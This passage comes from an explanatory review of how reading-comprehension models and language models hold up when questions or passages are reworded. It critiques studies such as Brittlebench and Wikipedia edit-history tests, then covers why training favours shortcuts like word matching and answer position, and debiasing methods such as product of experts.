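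RACE is the only one of the six benchmarks designed to test reading comprehension, although SciQ also supplies supporting paragraphs. However, the prompt that Lunardi and colleagues print includes only the question and the options. Their best score on RACE was 74%, well below the 83.2% that RoBERTa achieved in 2019, so the models probably answered without the passages. RACE also had the least consistent answers, but this may not be a failure of reading, because a model that has to guess about a story it has not seen may guess differently when the question is reworded.

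*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) excludes questions with passages to test models' existing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded questions from four benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B then answered all three wordings of each question with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three. This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions.

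That does not mean that a third of the questions have one wording that is much harder than another. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, whatever the wording or order, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all eight orders right for a given wording is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that it does so for only one or two of the three wordings is 1 − 0.66³ − 0.34³, or about 67%, so most questions would be selected even though no wording is harder for this model than another.

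Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaging it over all questions, and taking the negative base-2 logarithm. Higher scores mean more consistent accuracy. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.22 (0.11) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 (0.09).

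Larger models may well be more consistent, but the comparison is unfair to Llama 3.1 8B because Choi selected questions on which it was inconsistent. This also makes its improvement to 2.63 after fine-tuning on paraphrases hard to interpret, since almost any change to the model would make it more consistent on those questions. Two other small models, which were not used to select the questions, gained only 0.19 and 0.07 from the same fine-tuning.

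### Smaller losses in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, only one of which, LogiQA, supplies a short text with each question. GPT-4o paraphrased the questions by changing the vocabulary, by changing the sentence structure, or with no restriction on the method. The study also tested word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces and split words.

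The table shows how far accuracy fell in the worst version of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrases | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

Paraphrases had little effect on any model except GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning at the lowest setting. Word-level changes hurt performance much more, so a model can handle paraphrases well and still be sensitive to spelling and spacing.

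The losses may be small because the models have become nearly invariant to paraphrase, at least on these benchmarks, or because GPT-4o's paraphrases are easier than the original questions. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model tends to standardise the wording, and that other models may prefer model-written text.

Most of this evidence comes from questions without passages, which limits what it shows about reading. If a model changes its answer when a general-knowledge question is reworded, its recall depends on the wording. In reading comprehension, the answer is in the passage, and rewording the question changes how closely the question matches the right sentence and the wrong ones. Gan and Ng tested this directly with misleading paraphrases, but the language-model results above include no equivalent test.

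### Checking the paraphrases

A model that changes its answer when a question is paraphrased is at fault only if the correct answer has stayed the same. In Gan and Ng's crowdworker ratings, 78.1% agreed that a paraphrase kept the original meaning. Without a filter to remove them, faulty paraphrases could easily have caused the whole three-point fall that Gan and Ng measured.

Paraphrases written by small models may be particularly unreliable. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models reword science questions from ARC for each other. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, far more than most of the losses in *Brittlebench*. Some paraphrases, when checked by hand, had added or omitted information. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies, although they also tested different models.

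| Study | Who wrote the paraphrases | How the study checked meaning | Passage supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ng, close set | A neural network | Two human raters for each | Yes |
| Gan and Ng, misleading set | The researchers | No ratings reported | Yes |
| Lunardi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Indirectly, from the models' answers | Probably not |
| Navarro Carranza | Two 7B models | Automatic checks and some manual inspection | No |
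| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-4o | A language model judged a sample, with some human annotation | LogiQA only |

Lunardi and colleagues' indirect check of their paraphrases is weak. Part of their evidence that the paraphrases are sound is that models give more distinct answers as more versions of a question are added. But adding versions can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and faulty paraphrases would also increase it.

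Few paraphrases mean exactly the same as the original. For example, builders' lorries may have used the Marn bridge before it opened to traffic, so a reader could object that even the reworded Marn question differs slightly in meaning. Romanou and colleagues use a more practical test. They accept a change if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to find it.

A paraphrase can meet that test and still be harder than the original question. A reader has to connect "vehicles" with "traffic" to answer the new Marn question, but not the original. The best check would be to give the two versions to separate groups of people and compare their scores. If people also did worse on the new version, some of a model's drop in score would come from the added difficulty. Gan and Ng's crowdworkers rated the questions for meaning and fluency but did not answer them.

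Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question does not. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 95% of runs, and the wording has no effect. If a tester runs two versions of the question once each, there is a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) that one answer will be right and the other wrong. To find the effect of the wording, the tester has to run the original more than once and compare how often answers differ between those runs with how often they differ between versions. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation.

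Rewording only the questions a model got right overstates how much rewording hurts accuracy. Some of those answers were lucky and will be wrong on a second attempt, and any improvement on the other questions goes uncounted. Navarro Carranza tested all questions in both versions and found that rewording turned a minority of wrong answers into right ones.

### The worst of several rewordings

Some studies count a question as a failure if the model gets any one of several rewordings wrong. Occasional mistakes then inflate the failure rate, as they did for people on AddSent. If each of five rewordings has an independent 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, the model will fail on 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of the questions it originally answered correctly. With ten rewordings, it would fail on 40%.

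Some questions are more sensitive to rewording than others, so a model's errors on different paraphrases of the same question are not independent. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that cause errors on factual questions asked without a passage. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. GPT-5 was tested on 645 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, that it had answered correctly in their original wording. A single paraphrase led it to a wrong answer on 4.5% of these questions, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 11.9%. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 20.6%, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions.

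A model's score on paraphrased questions can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to eight paraphrases of each question in PopQA, a benchmark of facts about people, places and works. It answered 14.3% of the individual paraphrases correctly. It got every paraphrase right for only 3.8% of the questions, and at least one right for 24.3%. Fine-tuning on paraphrases made the model more consistent but did not increase the number of questions it could answer. The share of questions with every paraphrase right rose to 8.1%, while the share with at least one right fell slightly, to 23.0%.

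A worst-case score is useful to someone who needs a right answer however a user phrases the question. It should not be compared with an ordinary benchmark score, where the model has only one chance to fail each question. A fairer baseline would be the number of questions the model gets wrong at least once when the original wording is run the same number of times.

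## Rewording the passage

A tester can also keep the question and change the passage:

> Anna Keller designed the Marn bridge. Building started in 1931. Cars and lorries first crossed the river on it in 1936.
>
> Question: When did the Marn bridge open to traffic?

The answer is still 1936, but neither dated sentence now shares a content word with the question. The mechanical reader therefore picks the earlier sentence again and answers 1931.

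For real models, rewording the question and rewording the passage are different tests. A reworded question changes the match with every sentence of the passage, while an edit to the passage may change only one sentence, so a tester can see whether that sentence's position matters. An edited passage may also no longer support the answer. The original passage may have been in a language model's pre-training data, so a new version may be less familiar to the model as well as harder to match with the question.

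### Passages translated there and back

In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) translated SQuAD 1.1's development passages into each of 12 languages and back into English. RoBERTa's F1 fell by 1.6% on the passages translated through Spanish and by 20.1% on those translated through Hindi.

The translation might have changed the meaning, so the researchers asked people to use the translated text to answer 247 questions that RoBERTa had got wrong only on that version. Only 53 (21%) were fair tests, in which people found the answer and RoBERTa's answer was actually wrong. In one fair case, the passage says that a Harvard professor died in 1803, that the university's president, Joseph Willard, died a year later, and that a battle over their successors broke out in 1804. Asked when Willard died, RoBERTa answered 1803.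 In one unfair case, RoBERTa was asked where Kenya is and answered "on the equator", but the reference answer was "Africa".

Wu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 pick out fair cases from RoBERTa's failures, which produced a test set of 158 questions. Five other encoders lost 42% to 50% of their F1 on it. But Wu and colleagues estimated that only 69% of GPT-3.5's choices were right, so about 49 of the 158 questions may be unfair. Those questions could explain up to 31 of the 44 points that DeBERTa, the best encoder on the original passages, lost.

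### Passages from Wikipedia's edit history

Two years later the same group used human edits instead of machine translation. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) downloaded the full revision history of each Wikipedia article behind a benchmark's development set. They compared each revision with the one before it and kept pairs of paragraphs in which an editor had modified the text. When the earlier paragraph matched a benchmark passage, they replaced the passage with the later version. They left the questions and reference answers unchanged.

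An automatic check kept an edited passage only if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one question. For unanswerable questions, the check looked for the plausible wrong answers listed in SQuAD 2.0. The check confirms that the words of the answer are present, but they may no longer answer the question after the passage has been edited.

The study reports relative changes:

relative change = 100 × (edited score − original score) / original score

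Across 16 encoders, F1 fell by a relative 0.21% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 0.41% to 1.52% on SQuAD 2.0. A 1.52% fall is about 1.4 points for a model that starts at 90. The SQuAD 2.0 losses came mainly from answerable questions, where every encoder lost between 1.4% and 3.1%. Ten of the 16 improved slightly on unanswerable questions. Models would produce this pattern if they abstained a little more often on edited text.

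These small effects are averages over edits of every kind, many of them far from the answer. To find out which edits caused the failures, Wu and colleagues compared 384 SQuAD 2.0 cases in which at least one encoder went from right to wrong with an equal number in which all the encoders were right before and after the edit. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The kind of edit made little difference; copy-editing, for example, was common in both groups. The amount of text changed was also almost uncorrelated with failure.

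Models that find answers by matching nearby words would produce this clustering. But a careful reader also depends on the answer sentence more than on any other, and an edit there is the most likely to change the right answer. The clustering is therefore about equally consistent with a shortcut, a sentence that became harder to read, or a question whose right answer changed. In about a third of the failures, the answer sentence was untouched, so the model must have reacted to something elsewhere in the passage.

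The edit-history test measures more than rewording, because an editor can also add what is in effect a distractor. In one published example, the passage lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO was among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. An editor left Corzine's entry unchanged but added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, described as the CEO of another firm and a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B then changed their answer from Corzine to Winkelreid.

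### Test sets built from failures

Wu and colleagues built two challenge sets from the encoders' failures to see whether newer models make the same mistakes. Their program labelled the version of a paragraph that produced more failures as the edited one. It discarded questions that no encoder had answered correctly on the original and incorrectly on the edited version, and kept only pairs whose original was a SQuAD passage. If a passage had several edited versions, it chose the one with the most remaining questions. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

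On the first set, GPT-4o fell from 93.16% to 85.9%, a drop of 7.3 points (7.8% in relative terms), or a net 17 questions. The scores for language models use inclusion match, which accepts any response that contains a reference answer.

The choice between relative and absolute change matters more for weak models. On the second set, Falcon 7B fell from 32.81% to 23.53% and Qwen2.5-7B from 76.02% to 66.74%. Each lost 9.28 points, or 41 questions, but Falcon's relative loss is more than twice as large (28.3% against 12.2%) only because it started lower.

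An appendix gives results for some of the same models on all the edited passages. The table compares the relative changes, in per cent, in F1 for Flan-T5 XL and in inclusion match for the other models.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1, all | SQuAD 1.1, challenge | SQuAD 2.0, all | SQuAD 2.0, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89 | −8.62 | −0.92 | −7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38 | −15.61 | +0.39 | −9.59 |
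| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96 | −12.11 | −0.37 | −10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39 | −13.20 | −1.28 | −6.58 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.88 | −6.40 | −5.38 | −28.28 |
| Flan-T5 XL | −0.98 | −11.05 | −1.37 | −12.79 |

Apart from Falcon on SQuAD 2.0, none of these models lost more than 1.4% on the full sets. The challenge figures are much larger because of how the program chose the questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right on each of two equally easy versions of a passage, and its errors on the two are unrelated. Then 9% of its answers (0.9 × 0.1) will go from right to wrong, and another 9% from wrong to right. A tester who keeps only the first group will get a score of 100% on one version and 0% on the other, although the edit had no effect. RoBERTa's exact match on the 2023 test set is 100 on the original passages and 0 on the translated ones because the set consists of its own failures.

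Chance alone cannot explain GPT-4o's drop in performance in this way, because GPT-4o was not used in the selection. If its errors were unrelated to the encoders' errors, it would do equally well on both versions. The drop must therefore have a cause that also affects the encoders. All the models may be weak at the same kind of reading, the edited sentence may be harder for any reader, or the edit may have spoiled the question.

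Selection can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined test sets that were filtered with the help of one model and then used to rank several. Models with the same pre-trained base as the filtering model never rose in the ranking, and the paper warns that such sets can be unfairly hard for them. The edit-history challenge sets put encoders at this disadvantage against language models.

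### How many of the questions were still sound?

Two people answered questions from 210 of the edited passages on which an encoder had failed, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 86% of the cases valid, meaning that a person could still find the expected answer, compared with only 21% for machine translation. This shows that most of the encoders' failures were real. People also failed in the remaining 30 or so cases, but some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, since nobody answered the same questions from the original passages.

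Wu and colleagues report no such check for the challenge sets. If 14% of the questions in the SQuAD 1.1 set are also invalid, that is about 33 of the 234, roughly twice GPT-4o's net loss of 17. Every language model lost fewer than 14 points on both sets, so invalid questions could account for all of these losses, but only if the models failed nearly all of those questions and had no net loss on the rest. More likely, invalid questions explain part of each loss. The encoders' losses are harder to explain this way because several exceed 14 points, but the program selected the questions because the encoders failed them.

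A related experiment with reworded questions suggests that faulty items can have a large effect. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that exact match on HotpotQA fell from 37.0 to 27.4 when a language model paraphrased the questions, but only to 36.4 when that model also saw the correct answer and could keep the meaning fixed.

### Larger losses on other datasets

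Wu and colleagues also applied their edits to seven other datasets and tested 13 open language models of up to 14 billion parameters. They did not select these questions for failure. The average relative losses were:

| Dataset | Type of question | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no | −3.9 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | −4.7 |
| TyDi QA | written without sight of the answer | −8.6 |
| AdversarialQA (three sets) | written to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa | −11.0 to −12.7 |
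| DROP | simple arithmetic | −22.2 |

The AdversarialQA result is the most informative because its questions are about SQuAD's own passages. Edits to text from the same articles lowered most models' scores by about 1% on ordinary SQuAD questions and by more than 10% on AdversarialQA questions. The AdversarialQA questions depend more on exact details, and a model may misread those details after an edit, or the edit may remove them. Human scores on these edited sets would distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't report any.

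The DROP results are the least reliable. Many of the answers are calculated from numbers in the passage, so a small factual correction can change the answer while the answer key stays the same. If the question were how many years passed between the start of work on the Marn bridge and its opening, correcting the start date from 1931 to 1930 would change the answer from five to six. The individual results also vary suspiciously, from a loss of 7.8% for Llama 3.2 3B to 43.2% for Llama 3.2 1B.

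### Distance from the training text

The studies described so far compare an edited passage with the benchmark's original. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, instead compared edited passages with the version in a model's training data. This is possible only for models whose training data is public. They tested eight such models, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters: four from the OLMo family, two versions of Dolly, AmberChat and TinyLlama.

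For each edited passage, the researchers took the Wikipedia article with the same title from the model's training data. They used a small network to turn both texts into vectors and score how similar they were in meaning, and took the highest score as the passage's similarity to the training text. They then sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity and measured the model's accuracy in each, leaving out questions the model could answer without the passage.

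Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.1% when similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0, and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers fitted a straight line to each OLMo model's results on each dataset. On average, the fitted accuracy fell by about 6.6 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. The average fall was 8.35 points on SQuAD 2.0, 6.72 on BoolQ and 2.39 on HotpotQA.

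OLMo 2 scored 12.5% on BoolQ, although guessing on yes/no questions should give about 50%. This is probably because questions it could answer without the passage, 49% of its BoolQ cases, were removed. Its answers to the remaining questions were wrong without the passage, so repeating them would give a score of zero. The low score suggests that OLMo 2 mostly repeated its first answer or declined to answer, which the prompt allowed.

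That would be a reasonable response if the passage no longer dealt with the question. A faithful paraphrase keeps the original meaning and should get a high similarity score, so a passage scoring 0.15 has probably changed in content as well as wording. BoolQ has no answer phrase to look for, and the only filter removed passages shorter than 56 characters.

In the most important control, people answered questions sampled equally from the bins of four datasets. Their accuracy did not consistently decline as similarity fell, which is good evidence that the passages had not simply become unanswerable. Comparing slopes for people and models on the same questions would be a stricter test. The models' accuracy still declined when similarity was measured in three other ways, when the models had no instruction training, and when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. A search of the training data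 found at most 8.7% of the edited passages word for word.

### Memory or weak reading?

If a model has memorised the original passage, familiar wording may help it recall the answer, and each edit makes the passage less familiar. If it relies on word overlap, edits hurt because they tend to remove words that the passage shares with the question. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the original passage. Both explanations predict that accuracy falls as the passage moves away from the original. Removing questions that the model can answer without the passage does not distinguish between them, because a familiar passage may trigger a memory that the question alone does not.

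Separating them requires passages whose version in the training data differs from the one the question writer saw. Two comparisons would do this.

| Comparison | If memorised wording helps | If word overlap helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a passage written after the model's training ended | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Test two models trained on different versions of one passage | Each does relatively better on its own version | Both do better on the version the question writer saw |

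The second comparison may be possible with the models in the drift study. Dolly's training text comes from a collection published in 2020 and OLMo's from later collections, so the two were probably trained on different versions of some passages. The first comparison resembles the new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote for inference, where cues mattered more than memory, but it would still need a human check.

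Results on questions without passages are ambiguous in the same way. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when indirect references replaced the original wording, though GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. The paper links the drop to wording familiar from training, but an indirect reference also takes an extra step to resolve.

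### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have replicated either edit-history study on the leading models of 2026. The nearest equivalent is *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), which concerns systems that retrieve documents for a language model to read (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The researchers gave four language models 2,391 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. The pages came in 14 forms, including the original, summaries, lists of facts, and versions in which Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B had paraphrased every paragraph.

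For each form, Ross and colleagues measured answer retention, meaning whether a page known to contain the answer still supported it after the change. Retention affected accuracy most. When it was high, wording, structure and length had little effect. This fits the suspicion that spoiled questions cause much of the loss in accuracy in the edit-history tests, and suggests that these models handle paraphrased text well.

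For these questions, which people typed into Google, rewording the passage is a weaker test of reliance on word overlap than it would be for SQuAD. The people asking had not seen the page that would answer them, so their questions shared fewer words with it for a paraphrase to remove.

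## Why training favours shortcuts, and attempts to remove them

Models come to depend on word matching and type matching even though these rules fail on some of SQuAD's training questions, which should push a model beyond them. To explain this, researchers have studied what share of training questions a shortcut solves and how easily a network learns the shortcut compared with the intended skill.

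### An easy and a hard version of each question

For *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the makers of RACE, built training data in which they could vary the share of shortcut questions and keep almost everything else the same. Each SQuAD question they used has an easy version that a shortcut solves and a hard version that requires recognising a paraphrase.

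Their first dataset concerns type matching. They made each pair in three steps:

1. Take a question that begins with "who", "when" or "where" and whose answer sentence contains no other phrase of the right type.
2. Translate the question into German, then Chinese, then back into English. Keep the result only if the answer sentence contains at most 25% of its content words.
3. Use the full passage for the hard version. For the easy version, delete every other sentence that contains a phrase of the right type, so that one candidate remains.

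One of the questions is "When did Luther graduate?" In the hard passage, Luther enters the University of Erfurt in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506. The easy passage omits the sentence about 1501.

The second dataset concerns word matching and varies the passage instead of the question. Lai and colleagues chose questions that share at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, then paraphrased that sentence in the same way. The hard passage contains only the paraphrase, while the easy one also keeps the original sentence, so word matching is enough to find the answer. The two datasets have 7,072 and 8,514 pairs.

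To check the data, the researchers read 20 pairs from each dataset, 80 questions in all, and could answer 76. Of the 36 hard questions they could answer, 30 required recognising the paraphrase. The intended shortcut solved 36 of the 40 easy questions. The mislabelled items probably make the differences between the two versions look smaller than they are.

BiDAF's F1 score on the hard test questions of the type-matching dataset fell from 69 when all the training questions were hard to 55 when 90% of them were easy. Its score on the easy test questions hardly changed. BERT scored higher but declined in the same way, and both models showed the same trend on the word-matching dataset.

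The experiment by Lai and colleagues supports the claim that a shortcut question teaches a model less than the hard question it replaces, but not their stronger conclusion that a high share of shortcut questions hinders a model from learning to recognise paraphrases. Each shortcut question takes the place of a hard one, so when 90% are shortcut questions, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions are hard. BiDAF would almost certainly score well below 55 if it trained on those 630 alone, so the shortcut questions need not do any harm.

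Guessing also affects the scores. Even when trained only on hard questions, both models did much better on the easy test questions. A model that picks any phrase of the right type will sometimes be right on a hard question and always right on an easy one. To remove this advantage, the researchers replaced the people, times and places in the hard passages with random ones, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". Models trained only on these altered hard questions did about equally well on the easy and hard versions, and the gap reopened as the share of easy training questions grew. The main result therefore does not depend on guessing, although the altered passages no longer make much sense.

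### Why the network learns the shortcut first

In the same study, the researchers measured how quickly BERT learns each version by training it on 1,000 easy questions or their 1,000 hard counterparts and testing it on those same questions. In the type-matching dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 90 after 250 training steps on the easy version and 350 on the hard one.

They then restricted how much information BERT could use. Its last layer describes each word with 768 numbers, called hidden units, and the researchers hid some of these from the component that selects the answer. After 400 training steps, BERT needed 96 units to reach an F1 of 91 on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones. Both measures followed the same pattern on the word-matching dataset.

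These figures fit the idea that shortcuts are easier to learn, but the easy passages also differ in other ways. They are shorter in the type-matching dataset, which leaves fewer wrong spans to choose from, and they contain the answer twice in the word-matching dataset. The figures of 96 and 384 also do not measure how large a network each skill needs, because hiding units in the last layer leaves the rest of the network intact.

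When the training data mixed easy and hard versions of the questions, the models improved on the easy ones first. With 10% easy questions, BiDAF's F1 was soon 27 points higher on easy test questions than on hard ones. The gap then shrank to 24 points as F1 on the hard questions passed 60. With 90% easy questions, F1 on the easy test questions climbed to about 85 in the first few hundred steps, and F1 on the hard ones barely moved over the next 800.

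Lai and colleagues suggest that this follows from how training works. Each step changes the network in the direction that most reduces its average error. If a shortcut solves 90 of every 100 training questions, the network makes few errors once it learns the shortcut, and the other ten questions have little effect on the average. If the shortcut solves only ten, the other 90 keep producing large errors until the network learns something else. The learning curves are consistent with this explanation, but a shortage of hard questions would produce similar curves.

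### Answers in the first sentence

A network can also learn a shortcut from the answer's position in the passage. In SQuAD 1.1, 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers are in the first sentence. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models on only those questions and tested them on the ordinary development set.

| F1 on SQuAD 1.1, by training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
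|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, same number | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Only answers in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| The same questions, passage cut to its first sentence | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |

XLNet, another pre-trained model, represents the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, but this helped only a little. BERT scored 85.8 on development questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest.

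Shuffling the sentences restores most of the score without changing any question or answer, so the low scores come from the position of the answers. Extractive models are prone to this because their output is a pair of positions. Cutting the later sentences from the passage also helps, probably because the network then can't learn to reject them.

Ordinary SQuAD training does not produce this position bias. BERT trained on the full dataset scored 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was elsewhere. Position bias therefore does not explain BERT's high score on SQuAD, although it is good evidence that networks will use almost any regularity that works on their training data.

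### Which shortcut do models prefer?

In the study by Shinoda and colleagues, each of the three shortcuts (position, word matching and type matching) solves every training question, so none is more common than another. The most informative test questions can be solved by only one shortcut. For example, only the position shortcut works if the answer is in the first sentence, a later sentence shares more words with the question, and the passage contains several phrases of the right type.

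On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, BERT and RoBERTa did best where only the position shortcut worked. The training data favoured none of the three shortcuts, so this preference must come from how easily the models learn each one.

The same study compared two shortcuts on RACE and on ReClor, a multiple-choice benchmark that requires logical reasoning. One shortcut picks the option containing the word with the highest z-statistic, which is "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor. The other picks the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage or question. Early in training, the models did better on questions that only the word-overlap shortcut answers correctly, but by the end they did better on those that only the single-word shortcut answers correctly. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models can already compare words through attention, while a model needs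 hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" tends to appear in correct options.

They measured ease of learning by description length. Suppose a sender uses a model's predictions to encode the answers as briefly as possible for a receiver who has the passages and questions but not the answers. An answer to which the model gives probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 needs one bit and a probability of 1/16 needs four. The model starts untrained and predicts the answers in each new portion of the data before learning from it. If it picks up a shortcut quickly, most of the later answers need few bits and the total description length is low.

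The table gives the totals in thousands of bits for sets of questions that only the named shortcut solves. The sets differ in size between benchmarks, so the totals can be compared only within a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
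| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Word overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Word overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Most of the totals agree with the shortcuts the models adopted, but RoBERTa's on SQuAD do not. Word matching has the shortest description there, although RoBERTa did best where only the position shortcut worked. The difference of 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, since it is larger than the 0.29 that puts position ahead for BERT. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is better than BERT at learning to match words. That would explain the short description, but not why RoBERTa adopted the position shortcut anyway. Description length is therefore only a rough guide to which shortcut a model will adopt.

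### Adding counterexamples

If shortcuts take over because they solve so many training questions, an obvious remedy is to add questions on which they fail, such as those with AddSent distractors or misleading paraphrases. Shinoda and colleagues looked for the share of such counterexamples at which BERT does equally well whether or not a shortcut works. They fixed the training set at 5,000 questions for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE, and varied the share of counterexamples to one shortcut at a time.

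| Shortcut | Share of counterexamples at which the scores are equal |
|---|---|
| Position (SQuAD) | 70% |
| Single word (RACE) | 80% |
| Word overlap (RACE) | 90% |
| Word matching (SQuAD) | almost none equalises them |
| Type matching (SQuAD) | almost none equalises them |

BERT seems to need fewer counterexamples to avoid a shortcut that is easier to learn, possibly because a network that learns a rule quickly also quickly learns when the rule fails. The 70% share of counterexamples needed for the position shortcut also fits the results of Ko and colleagues. About 68% of SQuAD's training answers are outside the first sentence, so the ordinary dataset already has nearly enough counterexamples, and BERT shows no position bias after training on it.

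Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of training questions is not enough for word matching and type matching. But equal scores on questions that these shortcuts can and can't solve may be the wrong target. A question about a passage with one date could be easier than one about a passage with five, even for a model that reads both properly.

### Training against a known shortcut

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes how the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, a simple model that can use nothing but the shortcut. They then train the main model in combination with it. If the main model gives candidate *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the bias-only model gives it *b*ᵢ, the combined probability is

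*p̂*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ.

This combination is called a product of experts. Training adjusts only the main model, using the error of the combined probabilities. At test time, the main model answers alone.

The Marn passages show the effect. Suppose the candidate answers are 1931 and 1936, and 1936 is always correct. The bias-only model matches words, and the main model starts with no preference. The error is −ln *p̂*, where *p̂* is the predicted probability of 1936.

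| Training passage | Bias-only model, 1936 | Main model, 1936 | Combined, 1936 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It opened to traffic in 1936") | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Edited (the approach road opened in 1931) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Edited, after the main model has improved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Without the bias-only model, the first two errors would both be 0.69, and both passages would affect the main model's training equally. When the two models are combined, the main model learns little from the original passage, because word matching already solves it. The edited passage produces a large error, which the main model can reduce only by learning something that word matching misses.

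The formula assumes that, once the right answer is known, the shortcut and the rest of the input carry independent information. Real data often violates this assumption. Clark and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding two code words to inference data, one that usually revealed the label and another that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first was unreliable, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label it indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's expected mistake, so it lowered the probability of the shortcut's label instead of ignoring the shortcut.

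The learned-mixin method replaces the bias-only model's prediction *b*ᵢ with *b*ᵢ raised to a power *g*, which the main model sets for each example. At *g* = 1 this gives the ordinary product of the two models' predictions, and at *g* = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. Training can push *g* towards 0, so one version adds a penalty to keep the bias-only model's contribution strong.

Clark and colleagues tested these methods with an improved BiDAF on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The bias-only model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. A second, tailored version ignored pronouns and numbers.

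| F1 | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Product, word overlap | 44.4 | 55.7 | 78.2 |
| Product, tailored overlap | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty, word overlap | 48.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty, tailored overlap | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

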